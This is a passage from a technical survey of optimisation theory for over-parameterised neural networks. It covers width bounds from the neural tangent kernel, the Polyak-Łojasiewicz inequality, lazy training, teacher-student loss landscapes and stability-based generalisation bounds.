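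Oymak and Soltanolkotabi had obtained a width bound of n‖X‖⁶/λ0⁴ a few months earlier. This is also n⁴/λ0⁴ in the worst case, but only n⁴/(d³λ0⁴) for evenly spread inputs.

Song and Yang originally claimed in their title that a quadratic width suffices, and Song and colleagues list that result as n² in their comparison table. Munteanu and colleagues point out that it holds only for special data. One condition is that the inner product of any two inputs is at most of order 1/√n. Random inputs have inner products of about 1/√d, so they need roughly as many dimensions as examples to meet this condition. With that many dimensions, a linear model can usually fit the data too.

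Munteanu and colleagues reduce the required width to n²/λ0² for arbitrary inputs by changing the initialization. They create the neurons in pairs with equal input weights and opposite output signs, so the network initially outputs exactly 0. They can then drop the factor 1/√m from the network, which multiplies its output by √m. Without the pairs, dropping the factor wouldn't help, because the initial error would also grow by √m.

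With an output scale of c, each neuron moves 1/c as far, while the distance at which neurons switch stays the same, so the bound n⁴/λ0⁴ on the width m becomes n⁴/(c²λ0⁴). Setting c² = m gives m² ≥ n⁴/λ0⁴, which is the quadratic bound m ≥ n²/λ0².

A still larger c lowers the requirement further, until only the condition at the start remains. In this extreme form of lazy training, a two-layer network with a large enough output scale can fit evenly spread inputs with about (n/λ0) log n weights.

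### Training the output weights too

These bounds all assume fixed output weights. In 2020, Nguyen and Mondelli's *Global Convergence of Deep Networks with One Wide Layer* studied deep networks with smooth activations in which every layer is trained. Earlier proofs for deep networks required every hidden layer to be wide, in one case with width of order n²⁴. Their proof requires only the first layer to be wide. The later layers can have constant width, as long as the width does not increase from the second layer on.

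Their lower bound on the gradient uses only the derivatives with respect to the second-layer weights. In a two-layer network these are the output weights, so the derivatives are the outputs of the hidden neurons, σ(wₖ·xᵢ). Let Φ be the n-by-m matrix of these outputs. If the network has no factor 1/√m, its tangent kernel is ΦΦᵀ plus a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, so PL\* holds wherever Φ has rank n. The required width now depends on λ\*, the smallest eigenvalue of the expected value of ΦΦᵀ/m. With the common Xavier initialisation, the first layer needs on the order of n²/λ\*² neurons. In networks with at least three layers, n neurons are enough if the second layer starts near zero and the later layers start with large weights, which again amounts to a large output scale.

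Song and colleagues train both layers of a two-layer network with a smooth activation. Their 2021 theorem requires n^(3/2)/d neurons, which amounts to n^(3/2) weights, for spread-out inputs with d at most about √n. The theorem assumes that the vector of all n targets has length at most 1. Targets of ordinary size give a vector of length √n, and the same calculation then gives a requirement of n^(3/2)/√d neurons.

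Their bound on the path length is also longer than the ‖r(θ0)‖/√μ from the ball theorems, by a factor of order √n. With the shorter path, a brief argument for gradient flow gives a linear width. Take standard normal input weights, small output weights and no factor 1/√m. If m is at least of order (n/λ\*) log² n, the smallest singular value of Φ at the start is about √(mλ\*/2) or more, as Oymak and Soltanolkotabi show in their analysis of training the output layer alone. Moving the weights a distance R changes Φ by at most B‖X‖R. While this is at most half of √(mλ\*/2), PL* holds with μ = mλ\*/8. The flow therefore stays in the ball if

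m ≥ 8B‖X‖·‖r(θ0)‖/λ\*.

Since ‖X‖ and ‖r(θ0)‖ are at most of order √n, about n/λ\* neurons are enough, up to logarithms. But this argument uses only the features that the random start provides, so a network with frozen hidden neurons could fit the data at about the same width. The argument also needs at least n neurons, because Φ has only m columns.

The table compares the bounds. The last two columns give the number of neurons each bound requires, ignoring constants and logarithms, when λ0 = λ\* = 0.1 and the inputs are evenly spread in √n dimensions (32 and 224).

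| Result | Activation | Layers trained | Data assumption | Sufficient width | n = 1,000 | n = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, 2018 | ReLU | first | no two inputs parallel | n⁶/λ0⁴ | 10²² | 1.6 × 10³² |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2019 | smooth | first | λ0 > 0 | n‖X‖²/λ0² | 3.2 × 10⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁹ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2019 | ReLU | first | λ0 > 0 | n‖X‖⁶/λ0⁴ | 3.2 × 10¹¹ | 5.6 × 10¹⁵ |
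| Song and Yang, 2019 | ReLU | first | λ0 > 0 | n⁴/λ0⁴ | 10¹⁶ | 6.3 × 10²² |
| Nguyen and Mondelli, 2020 | smooth | all | λ\* > 0 | n²/λ\*² | 10⁸ | 2.5 × 10¹¹ |
| Song and colleagues, 2021 | smooth | both | spread-out inputs, very small targets | n^(3/2)/(d·λ\*^(3/2)) | 3.2 × 10⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁶ |
| Munteanu and colleagues, 2022 | ReLU | first | λ0 > 0 | n²/λ0² | 10⁸ | 2.5 × 10¹¹ |
| Gradient flow argument above | smooth | both | λ\* > 0 | n/λ\* | 10⁴ | 5 × 10⁵ |
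| Floor from counting weights | any | first | spread-out inputs | n/d | 32 | 224 |

For 50,000 examples, even the linear bound asks for about a thousand times as many neurons as Zhang and colleagues used.

### What determines λ0

The angle φ between the two closest inputs sets an upper bound on λ0, as in the first ReLU proof. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi show that λ0 is at least of order δ/n² if every input is at least δ away from all the others and from their negatives. In terms of δ, the width they require is n⁹‖X‖⁶/δ⁴, which can reach 10⁴⁰ for 1,000 examples with δ = 0.1.

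When two inputs are close together, the kernel's smallest eigenvalue is smaller for a smooth activation than for the ReLU. The ReLU kernel falls off linearly with the angle φ between the inputs, but a smooth activation's kernel is flat at φ = 0, so its smallest eigenvalue for the pair is only of order φ². If only the first layer trains, the smallest eigenvalue at 1° is about 0.003 for the ReLU and 0.0001 for tanh.

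The dimension matters because it limits how many inputs can be far apart. Write t for the inner product of two inputs of length 1. The entries of the infinite-width ReLU kernel are then

t/4 + t²/(2π) + t⁴/(12π) + …,

and the coefficients add up to ½. The matrix with entries t^r is the Gram matrix of all r-fold products of the input coordinates. It is singular once n exceeds the number of distinct products, which is roughly d^r/r!. For random inputs and far fewer examples than that, its smallest eigenvalue is close to 1. Thus if n is much larger than d but much smaller than d², only the first term drops out and λ0 is about 0.25. Between d² and d⁴ the second term drops out too, and λ0 is about 0.09.

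λ0 therefore falls slowly if the dimension is high. Nguyen and Mondelli prove that λ\* stays above a constant for a broad class of random inputs as long as n grows no faster than a power of d. They add that the same is true of λ0, and that it is still at least of order (log n)^(−3/2) when n grows exponentially with d. Nguyen, Mondelli and Montufar (2020), in *Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, give matching upper and lower bounds for deep ReLU networks with one layer of about n neurons. In a fixed dimension the decline is much faster. Some pair among n points on the sphere is always within a distance of order n^(−1/(d−1)), so λ0 falls at least that fast, which in three dimensions means like 1/√n.

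The value 0.1 in the table is thus reasonable for random inputs in high dimensions but too high for real data with near-duplicates. A single pair of inputs 1° apart lowers λ0 to 0.003 or less, which multiplies 1/λ0² by more than 1,000 and 1/λ0⁴ by more than a million. This happens even if both inputs have the same target and are easy to fit together. Nguyen and Mondelli describe finding bounds that take the targets into account as an open problem for deep networks.

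### When the geometric rate is too slow to matter

A small eigenvalue also slows the guaranteed convergence, which was the basis of Francis Bach's objection to the PL condition. As Karimi and colleagues note, μ can be arbitrarily close to zero even for linear least squares, where it is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the Hessian. With μ/H = 10⁻⁶, 10,000 gradient steps reduce the PL bound on the loss by only 1%. Convex functions also satisfy the ordinary bound H‖θ0 − θ\*‖²/(2t) on the loss after t steps, where θ\* is a minimiser. After 10,000 steps, this bound is 10,000 times smaller than the largest initial loss that smoothness allows at that distance from θ\*.

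This objection applies to the first ReLU theorem. For n = 1,000 and λ0 = 0.1, its step count of (n²/λ0²)·log(1/ε) means 10⁸ steps to reduce the loss by each factor of e. Sharper proofs also lower the step count, because they allow larger steps. In Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's proof, the number of steps is proportional to ‖X‖²/λ0, which is about 300 for the evenly spread inputs in the table, ignoring constants.

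The main reply is that the smallest eigenvalue describes only the slowest part of training. Let λᵢ and vᵢ be the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a constant kernel. In a network that starts at zero, each step multiplies the error along vᵢ by 1 − ηλᵢ, so the length of the residual after t steps is

(Σᵢ (1 − ηλᵢ)²ᵗ (vᵢ·y)²)^(1/2).

Gradient descent therefore fits the directions with large eigenvalues first. Suppose the two eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.001, and 99% of the squared length of y lies in the direction with eigenvalue 0.5. With η = 1, the loss falls to about 1% of its initial value within ten steps, but reducing it by another factor of ten takes more than 1,000 steps.

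Song and Yang prove that a ReLU network follows a formula of this kind if its width is at least of order n⁶/λ0⁴, for a fixed scale of the initial weights. They also describe a conjecture by Arora, Du and colleagues that true labels lie mostly in the directions with large eigenvalues, which would explain why networks fit true labels faster than random labels.

This answers Bach's point about speed only for favorable targets, and it uses the kernel's whole spectrum rather than the PL inequality. It also doesn't reduce the required width, because the ball proofs still need the kernel's smallest eigenvalue to stay positive throughout the ball.

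### Fewer weights, kernel certificates and noise

Deep networks can come close to the minimum number of weights with narrow layers. Bombari, Amani and Mondelli (2022), in *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization*, prove a lower bound on the smallest kernel eigenvalue for deep networks with about n weights and as few as √n neurons, up to logarithmic factors, and derive a guarantee for gradient descent. Two adjacent layers of √n neurons have n weights between them, whereas the first layer of a two-layer network has only d weights per neuron.

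Two papers from 2026 address the assumption that the kernel is positive definite. *Wide neural networks with general weights* (Celli, 2026) gives an explicit lower bound on the determinant and eigenvalues of a different matrix, the covariance of the outputs of an infinitely wide random network. In the two-layer case, this matrix contains the expected value of ΦΦᵀ/m, so the bound also applies to the tangent kernel, up to constants, if the output weights and output bias are also trained.

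Lyu (2026), in *Checkable NTK Positivity and Finite-Width Gradient Descent for Scalar- and Vector-Valued PINNs*, studies two-layer networks trained to satisfy linear differential equations at sample points. The infinite-width kernel is positive definite exactly when the constraints are linearly independent, which a rank calculation can check before training. For ordinary regression with biases and a tanh activation, this condition reduces to the inputs being distinct. The rank calculation does not determine how large λ0 is, so Bach's objection still applies. The loss fell in all 770 training runs, and at widths above 16 the kernel's eigenvalue stayed at or above half its reference value at every checkpoint. The theorem requires a width more than twelve orders of magnitude larger than those in the experiments.

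Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, add random noise to gradient flow in deep networks and do not require the weights to stay near their initial values. Up to logarithms, the width m must be at least of order βn/λ\*, where a larger β means less noise. This is nearly linear in n for fixed β, but β must itself be at least of order n/λ\*, so the required width is again of order n²/λ\*², or 10⁸ neurons for 1,000 examples with λ\* = 0.1. The noise also keeps the guaranteed loss above a positive floor, and lowering that floor requires a larger β and therefore a wider network.

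For two-layer networks that train only the first layer at the usual output scale, an exact fit needs n weights, but these proofs still require about n², even when the inputs are well spread.

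## Objections since 2018: features that barely move and minima without PL

The ball theorems guarantee that a wide enough network fits its training data while its weights stay close to a random start. Critics have asked how much a network can learn about the data if its weights barely move. Others have shown that PL can fail right beside the global minima when a network has only a few more neurons than necessary.

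### Lazy training

In December 2018, two months after Du and colleagues' proof for ReLU networks, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, argued that such results owe more to the scale of the output than to the number of weights. Their argument compares two effects of a gradient step of size η. The loss falls by a fraction of about η‖∇L‖²/L. The Jacobian changes by a fraction of at most η‖∇L‖·‖H‖/‖J‖, where ‖H‖ measures the second derivatives of the predictions. If the loss falls much faster than the Jacobian changes, the model still behaves like its linear approximation when training ends. They call this lazy training. For the square loss it occurs when

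‖r(θ0)‖ · ‖H‖/‖J‖²

is small, the same ratio that Liu, Zhu and Belkin later used to tell the effect of width from that of scale.

If the model outputs 0 at the start, multiplying its output by c leaves the residual at −y but multiplies ‖H‖ by c and ‖J‖² by c², so the ratio shrinks like 1/c. This works for essentially any differentiable model. Chizat and colleagues prove that, over a fixed training time, the weights move a distance of order 1/c and the predictions stay within order 1/c of the linear approximation's.

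In the one-point example from the ball theorems, a factor c turns the condition for gradient flow into

c · R(1 − R/√m) ≥ 1,

which some radius satisfies as soon as m is at least 16/c². With c = 4, a single neuron is enough. During training its kernel then rises by only 12%, while at c = 1 it rises by 124%. Scaling up the output thus achieves what the theorem otherwise needs 16 neurons for, and it does so by making the model more nearly linear.

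In a two-layer network, the scale depends on the factor in front of the sum. The network becomes lazy as m grows if this factor is the usual 1/√m, but the neurons keep moving even at infinite width if it is 1/m. Researchers call this second case the mean-field limit.

The width proofs for smooth networks make the network so wide that J hardly changes within the ball, which puts training in the lazy regime almost by construction. Gradient descent then acts roughly as it would in linear regression on fixed features, which are the derivatives of the prediction with respect to the weights at the random start. This makes convergence easy to prove, but the network can no longer adapt its features to the data.

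### The cost in experiments

Chizat and colleagues measured this disadvantage by training a "student" network on targets generated by a fixed "teacher" network of the same kind. The teacher had three ReLU neurons and the student had 50. The student trained on 1,000 random inputs from the unit sphere in 100 dimensions. They arranged its neurons in cancelling pairs so that the student initially output 0, and varied the size of its initial weights. Making all the initial weights ten times larger has the same effect as multiplying the output by 100, because the output is a product of weights from two layers.

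The test loss rose with the size of the initial weights and levelled off at the loss of the linear approximation. Stopping early did not make the lazy networks generalise well. A two-dimensional version with 15 examples and 20 neurons shows why large initial weights hurt generalisation. Small and large initial weights both led to almost zero training loss, but the neurons turned towards the teacher's directions only when the initial weights were small. In another test, networks with the factor 1/√m generalised poorly as they grew wider, while the test loss with the factor 1/m stayed near zero.

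They then trained a standard convolutional network, VGG-11, on CIFAR-10 images for 70 epochs. They subtracted the network's initial output from its output and multiplied the result by a factor, which they varied from 1 to 10⁷. Accuracy dropped substantially as the factor grew, then leveled off. To give lazy training a better chance, they also trained much wider networks, with eight times the usual number of channels for VGG-11 and seven times for ResNet-18. The table compares these networks with two older methods that fit a linear model to fixed features.

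| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, standard training | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| Wide VGG-11, standard training | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Random features | not given | 84.2% |
| Features designed in advance | not given | 82.3% |
| Wide VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Wide ResNet, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The lazy networks also did badly on the training images, so poor generalisation alone does not explain the 28-point gap for VGG-11. Chizat and colleagues attribute the low training accuracy to a poorly conditioned linear approximation. They also mention a specially designed linearised convolutional network that avoids this problem and reaches 77.4%, so better conditioning can recover part of the gap. Poor conditioning also slows the geometric convergence rate in the ball theorems. Bach's objection to the PL condition therefore applies here, and a guarantee of eventual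 convergence would have been of little use.

The paper concludes that the networks that perform well are far from the lazy regime, though it does not deny that very wide networks are lazy.

### A task that defeats fixed features

A theorem that Yehudai and Shamir proved in 2019 supports the experiments. Let the target be a single ReLU neuron, max(0, v·x), with Gaussian inputs. They showed that kernel methods, including the tangent kernel, cannot account for learning even this function unless the number of neurons is exponential in the input dimension. Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020) recall the result in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*. Fixed features have to be chosen before v is known, whereas a trained neuron only has to turn towards v. Yehudai and Shamir later proved that gradient descent on one neuron does this and that its loss falls exponentially.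 Xu and Du (2023) cite that proof in *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron*.

The separation concerns the error on new inputs. The ball theorems still guarantee that a lazy network can fit any finite training set generated by this neuron, but the network cannot recover the neuron at a reasonable width.

### What the ball theorems claim

None of this refutes the ball theorems, which are about the training loss. They hold for arbitrary labels, including random ones, which have no pattern to learn. The theorems can therefore explain how gradient descent finds an exact fit without explaining why networks predict well on new data.

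PL also does not require laziness. As the example with a non-linear output function showed, PL can hold at any width even when the kernel K changes a great deal, as long as K's smallest eigenvalue stays well above zero. Even the convergence proof of Chizat and colleagues for over-parameterised models requires only this condition on K to obtain a geometric rate. In that proof, the predictions follow a gradient flow in a geometry that changes with K.

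This reply is a better defense of the inequality than of the width bounds. For ordinary networks with a linear output, most proofs that hold at finite width establish that the smallest eigenvalue stays positive by showing that the Jacobian or the kernel hardly changes. Those theorems therefore do describe lazy networks, although later work proves PL for some networks whose features move.

### Global minima where PL fails

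The other objection arises in the teacher-student setting with few neurons. The teacher computes the sum of max(0, vᵢ·x) over k neurons, and the student computes the same kind of sum over m neurons w₁, …, wₘ. The loss is the population loss, which is half the expected squared error over Gaussian inputs. Safran and colleagues assume that the teacher's vectors vᵢ have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other.

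The global minima are exactly the points where each student neuron is a non-negative multiple of one teacher vector and the coefficients for each teacher vector add up to 1. If m = k, each student neuron equals a different teacher vector, and the minima are isolated. The loss is strongly convex around each of them, with a constant of about 0.09, so PL holds there. If m is larger than k and no student neuron is zero, at least two student neurons share a teacher vector. They can divide it in any proportion, so the minima form a continuum.

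PL fails when two such neurons tilt away from each other. Take one teacher neuron v of length 1 and two student neurons

w₁ = ½v + εu and w₂ = ½v − εu,

where u has length 1 and is perpendicular to v. The two still add up to v. If both are active on an input, their outputs sum to v·x, which is the correct answer, and if both are inactive the answer 0 is also correct. The student errs only if exactly one of them is active, which happens in a thin wedge of inputs around the hyperplane v·x = 0. The wedge has a probability of order ε, and the errors in it are also of order ε.

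The squared error is therefore of order ε² on a fraction ε of the inputs, which gives a loss of order ε³. The gradient averages the error itself, so it is of order ε². Working out the integrals for small ε gives

L ≈ 4ε³/(3π) and ½‖∇L‖² ≈ 4ε⁴/π².

Dividing the second by the first shows that μ can be at most about 3ε/π at this point. This bound goes to zero as the neurons approach the minimum, so no positive μ works in any neighbourhood of the minimum. With a single student neuron at v + εu, the loss is about ε²/4 and half the squared gradient is about ε²/8, so their ratio stays near ½.

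Quadratic growth also fails, because the loss is only of order ε³ at a distance of √2·ε from the nearest minimum. The minima form a line along which only the split of v between the two neurons changes, but the loss is also flat to second order when the neurons tilt apart, which moves them off this line.

Safran and colleagues prove that PL fails in this way near every global minimum without a zero neuron, however many extra neurons the student has. The loss is not convex near any of these minima either. The bad points are rare, though. Around a minimum where the student neurons divide every teacher vector equally, the loss curves upwards in most directions perpendicular to the neurons, and the bad points come only from displacements that nearly cancel within each group. They conjecture that the loss has a slightly stronger version of this property, and prove that gradient descent with small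 random perturbations converges from a nearby start for functions that have it.

### Why both results are true

The ball theorems assume n training examples and a width that grows with n. The population loss corresponds to infinitely many examples, and a finite number of weights cannot give the kernel full rank on all of them, so no finite width meets the theorems' condition. Chizat and colleagues had already proved that when the weights cannot fit every example, lazy training still converges geometrically, but to a local minimum that may not be global.

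The loss near the minimum also differs when the training set is finite. A Gaussian input falls into the wedge with probability about 4ε/π. With 1,000 examples and ε = 10⁻⁵, the wedge is almost certainly empty, so the tilted neurons fit every training example exactly. They are then another global minimum of the training loss, even though they violate PL for the population loss.

More generally, suppose only the input weights train, and no example lies exactly on the boundary of a neuron at some exact fit. Close enough to that fit, no neuron switches on or off for any example, so the loss is the same as in a linear regression that has an exact solution. The loss therefore satisfies PL* there, with the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of K as its constant. But this neighbourhood shrinks as the training set grows, because with more examples a smaller change in the weights can switch a neuron. The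 counterexample therefore rules out a PL constant that holds for unlimited data at a fixed width, which the ball theorems never guaranteed.

### Extra neurons can slow training down

The flat directions affect the speed of training as well as the proofs. In the example with two student neurons, gradient flow keeps them symmetric and reduces the tilt ε at the rate 2ε²/π. After a long time t, the tilt is about π/(2t) and the loss is about 1.6/t³. With one student neuron, the loss near the minimum falls like e⁻ᵗ. Reducing the loss from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² takes about 14 units of time with one neuron and more than 11,000 with two.

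Xu and Du proved that this is the typical behaviour. They train a student network with two or more neurons, starting from small random weights, to learn a single teacher neuron. With high probability, gradient descent reaches a global minimum, and the loss after T steps is at most of order T⁻³. They also prove a matching lower bound for gradient flow, so a sharper analysis could not restore the exponential rate.

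In the proof, training has three phases. While the student neurons are still short, they all turn towards the teacher. They then grow, and the gap between their combined length and the teacher's shrinks exponentially until it is nearly closed. In the third phase, the neurons still differ from one another in the directions perpendicular to the teacher, and these differences shrink only like 1/t. Training a single student neuron does not slow down, because there are no other neurons for it to differ from.

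A weaker inequality suffices for convergence at these slower rates. PL requires the gradient norm to be at least a constant multiple of the square root of the loss. Łojasiewicz's inequality allows other powers, and near a minimum a higher power is a weaker requirement. Xu and Du use ‖∇L‖ ≥ κL^(2/3) for some constant κ > 0. Since gradient flow lowers the loss at rate ‖∇L‖², L^(−1/3) then grows by at least κ²/3 per unit of time, so the loss at time t is at most 27/(κ⁶t³).

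*A Local Convergence Theory for Mildly Over-Parameterized Two-Layer Neural Network* (Zhou, Ge and Jin, 2021) covers teachers with several neurons. It replaces the ReLU with the absolute value and sets each output weight equal to the length of the neuron's input weight vector. If the teacher neurons' directions are well separated, the gradient norm is bounded below by a multiple of the first power of the loss, ‖∇L‖ ≥ κL, wherever the loss is below a threshold. Gradient descent started there reaches loss ε in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε, and every student neuron that has not shrunk to zero ends up aligned with a teacher neuron. The threshold and the rate depend on the teacher but not on the number of student neurons.

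The proof considers the direction that moves each student neuron towards its share of the nearest teacher neuron, and shows that this direction has a large enough component along the negative gradient. The part of the error that comes from the average of each group of student neurons behaves as if the student had exactly as many neurons as the teacher. The rest of the error comes from neurons whose activation patterns differ from the teacher's, as in the wedge, and is small when the loss is small.

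Getting below the threshold is the difficult part. The random initialisation that Zhou and colleagues analyse needs a number of neurons exponential in the input dimension, or exponential in k if one first estimates the subspace containing the teacher's vectors. Zhou's thesis, *Optimization Dynamics in Mildly Overparametrized Models* (2024), extends the local result to networks with ordinary output weights, provided training includes weight decay.

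### Where gradient descent gets stuck

Extra neurons make the region around the global minima flatter, but they can also remove bad local minima elsewhere. Safran and colleagues considered splitting one neuron of a bad local minimum into two that point the same way and add up to the original. If the lengths of all the neurons sum to at most k, splitting a suitable neuron turns the minimum into a saddle, from which gradient descent can escape. Every local minimum found in 500 runs for each k from 6 to 100 met this condition. The theorem does not rule out new minima in the wider network.

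*Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) derives equations, for the same kind of network, for the inner products among student and teacher neurons, which determine the population loss exactly. The bad minima can be grouped by how many student neurons point away from the teacher neuron they should match. The other neurons adjust to offset the error this causes, and this cancels the gradient that would otherwise turn the misplaced neurons around. The table shows where 10,000 random starts ended for a teacher with 17 neurons.

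| Student neurons pointing the wrong way | 17 student neurons | 18 student neurons | 19 student neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

One extra neuron eliminates the simplest family, but the more complicated ones remain in a form that splitting a neuron does not produce. The exact percentages are uncertain. The listed families account for only 81% of the runs with 18 neurons. In a separate comparison of training methods, plain gradient descent reached the global minimum in 64% of runs with 18 neurons and 77.5% with 19. When it also trained the output weights, it succeeded in 99.5% of runs with 19 neurons.

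These teachers had perpendicular neurons. For some other teachers, widening the student does not remove every bad minimum. Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, constructed a teacher with three neurons and two-dimensional inputs whose population loss has a bad local minimum for every student with at least three neurons. They checked their proofs with the proof assistant Lean. The result does not establish how often a random start leads to such a minimum. Like the failure of PL, it concerns the population loss, so it does not contradict the ball theorems.

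The same paper shows how to remove these minima. A ReLU is the sum of an even and a linear function, max(0, z) = ½|z| + ½z. With output weights of 1, the population loss therefore splits into the loss of the even parts and

⅛‖Σwⱼ − Σvᵢ‖²,

which penalises a mismatch between the linear parts. A direct linear connection from input to output, trained along with the rest, can reduce the second term to zero whatever the neurons do. Zimmermann and colleagues prove that no bad local minima with non-negative output weights then remain, as long as the teacher's output weights are positive, its input weights lie in a plane, and the student is at least as wide.

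With finite data, training can also fail by pushing a neuron's threshold beyond all the data, so that the neuron is off for every example or active for every example. In *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026) trained students on teachers with 2 to 16 neurons that had thresholds, and counted how often the loss fell below 10⁻¹⁸. Teachers whose neurons pointed in very different directions were the easiest to match, and those with similar neurons were the hardest. When the teacher's neurons were similar, failed runs more often left the student with such a neuron. When they were dissimilar, failed runs more often ended in a minimum where every student neuron still switched within the data. Training the output weights faster, or the thresholds more slowly, raised the success rate for all types of teacher.

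Neurons that are off for every example contribute to the flat regions that the ball theorems avoid by keeping the weights near their start.

Even successful training can pass close to points where PL fails. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) fully analyses the case of two student neurons and two teacher neurons, where the teachers have length 1 and are at most 90° apart. Every stationary point with two non-zero student neurons is a global minimum or a saddle, and gradient flow on the population loss reaches a global minimum from almost every starting point. If the initial weights are small, both student neurons typically first turn towards the line halfway between the teachers and grow until they nearly reach a saddle. They then separate, each moving towards a different teacher.

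For perpendicular teachers, the gradient at this saddle is zero, but the loss is about 0.09, or 13% of its value at zero weights. The flow typically comes closer to the saddle when the initial weights are smaller. The best PL* constant for the whole path therefore tends to zero as the initial weights shrink, although the flow still ends at a global minimum.

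## 2017 to 2021: generalisation bounds from PL and from distance travelled

The ball theorems do not explain why trained networks predict well on new data. From 2017, some researchers tried to derive a generalisation bound from the PL inequality. If PL holds, replacing one training example should only move the minimum slightly, and a model that hardly depends on any single example cannot have memorised its data. A second approach, from 2019, uses the fact that the weights of a wide network travel only a short distance.

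### Stability and the generalisation gap

Let ℓ(θ; z) be the loss on one example z, which consists of an input and its target. Suppose all examples are independent draws from the same distribution. The population loss P(θ) is the expected value of ℓ(θ; z) for a new draw, and the training loss is now the average

L(θ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(θ; zᵢ).

The generalisation gap is P − L at the trained weights. After an exact fit, L is zero, so the gap equals the population loss P.

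To bound the gap, pick one training example z at random and replace it with a fresh draw z′. Let θ̂ be the result of training on the original set and θ̂′ the result of training on the changed one. The second run never used z, so its expected loss on z is the expected population loss. The first run did use z, so its expected loss on z is the expected training loss. Therefore

E[P(θ̂) − L(θ̂)] = E[ℓ(θ̂′; z) − ℓ(θ̂; z)].

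The expected gap equals the amount by which the loss on an example rises when training no longer includes it. Training is stable if this amount is small. A model that always predicts 0 is perfectly stable but may still have a large population loss, so a small gap is useful only if the training loss is small too.

On-average stability limits only the right-hand side of this formula. Uniform stability, which Bousquet and Elisseeff introduced in 2002, is much stricter. It limits the change in the loss on every possible test example, for every pair of training sets that differ in one example.

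### From PL to stability

Charles and Papailiopoulos (2017), in *Stability and Generalization of Learning Algorithms that Converge to Global Optima*, derived stability from PL without analysing the individual steps of the training algorithm. They assume that the gradient of every ℓ has length at most G, and that the training loss satisfies PL with the same constant μ for every training set. Let L′ be the training loss on the changed set, and suppose for now that both runs reach exact minimisers.

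At θ̂′ the gradient of L′ is zero. Since L and L′ differ in a single term,

∇L(θ̂′) = (1/n) · (∇ℓ(θ̂′; z) − ∇ℓ(θ̂′; z′)),

which has length at most 2G/n. By PL, a small gradient means a small excess loss:

L(θ̂′) − L* ≤ (1/(2μ)) · (2G/n)² = 2G²/(μn²).

Quadratic growth turns this into a distance. Some minimiser of L lies within 2G/(μn) of θ̂′. If θ̂ is that minimiser, the loss on any example differs between the two runs by at most G times this distance, so training is uniformly stable with constant

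2G²/(μn).

If each run stops with an excess loss of ε, its final point is within √(2ε/μ) of a minimiser, which adds at most 2G√(2ε/μ) to the bound. For this to be no larger than the main term, ε must be of order G²/(μn²). Gradient descent converges geometrically under PL, so the number of steps it needs to reach this accuracy grows only like log n. For strongly convex losses, the result matches Bousquet and Elisseeff's bound up to a constant factor.

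### Which minimiser each run reaches

Quadratic growth bounds the distance from θ̂′ to the nearest minimiser of L, but this does not establish stability if the first run reached a different minimiser, as it may have. Charles and Papailiopoulos therefore assume that θ̂ is the minimiser of L closest to θ̂′. They call this assumption "extremely strict" and say that it generally fails when there are infinitely many global minima, as is usual for an over-parameterised network.

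It already fails for gradient descent on a linear model with two weights. Suppose the training set is one example with input (1, 0) and target 1, and the replacement has input (0, 1) and target 1. Starting from (0, 0), gradient descent ends at (1, 0) on the original example and at (0, 1) on the replacement. The exact fits of the original example form the line θ₁ = 1, and the point on it closest to (0, 1) is (1, 1), where neither run ended. The second result is therefore at distance 1 from the nearest minimiser for the original example, but √2 from the first result.

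Other algorithms can do far worse. If every training input is (1, 0), the loss does not depend on θ₂, so an algorithm can set θ₂ to any value, including one that depends on the targets. Both runs can then be optimal for both training sets and still give very different predictions for a test input of (0, 1).

A second theorem by Charles and Papailiopoulos avoids the assumption by using a weaker notion, pointwise hypothesis stability, which measures the expected change in the loss on an example z when z is removed from the training set. The loss on z is n times the full training loss minus n − 1 times the training loss without z, so the proof uses only the two training losses at the two minimisers. A training loss has the same value at all its global minimisers, so it does not matter which one a run reaches. The resulting stability constant is 2G²/(μ(n − 1)), almost the same as before.

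The weaker notion gives a weaker guarantee, however. If the loss never exceeds M and the stability constant is s, then with probability at least 1 − δ the gap is at most

√((M² + 12Mns)/(2nδ)).

With s of order 1/(nμ), this is of order 1/√(nμ).

### Lei and Ying's bound

Lei and Ying (2021), in *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Learning with Gradient-Dominated Objective Functions*, kept the idea of comparing losses and used on-average stability. Because z and z′ have the same distribution, the formula for the gap also takes the form

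E[P(θ̂) − L(θ̂)] = n · E[L(θ̂′) − L(θ̂)].

At exact minimisers, the right-hand side is n times an excess training loss, which PL bounds directly. If gradients have length at most G, the expected gap is at most 2G²/(nμ). This bound has the same constant as the uniform theorem but does not require any assumption about matching minimisers.

They then remove the bound on the gradients, which can be very large for a network and infinite for least squares on an unbounded domain. Instead they assume that each ℓ is non-negative and has smoothness constant h. Then ‖∇ℓ‖² ≤ 2hℓ, so an example with a small loss also has a small gradient. Putting this into the PL step gives

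E[P(θ̂) − L*] ≤ (2h/(nμ)) · E[P(θ̂) + L*].

The population loss appears on both sides. If n ≥ 4h/μ, the factor in front is at most ½, which implies that E[P(θ̂)] is at most 3E[L*]. Using this on the right-hand side gives a bound of 8h·E[L*]/(nμ). For training that stops early, the theorem becomes

E[P(θ̂) − L*] ≤ 16h·E[L*]/(nμ) + (2h/μ)·E[L(θ̂) − L*].

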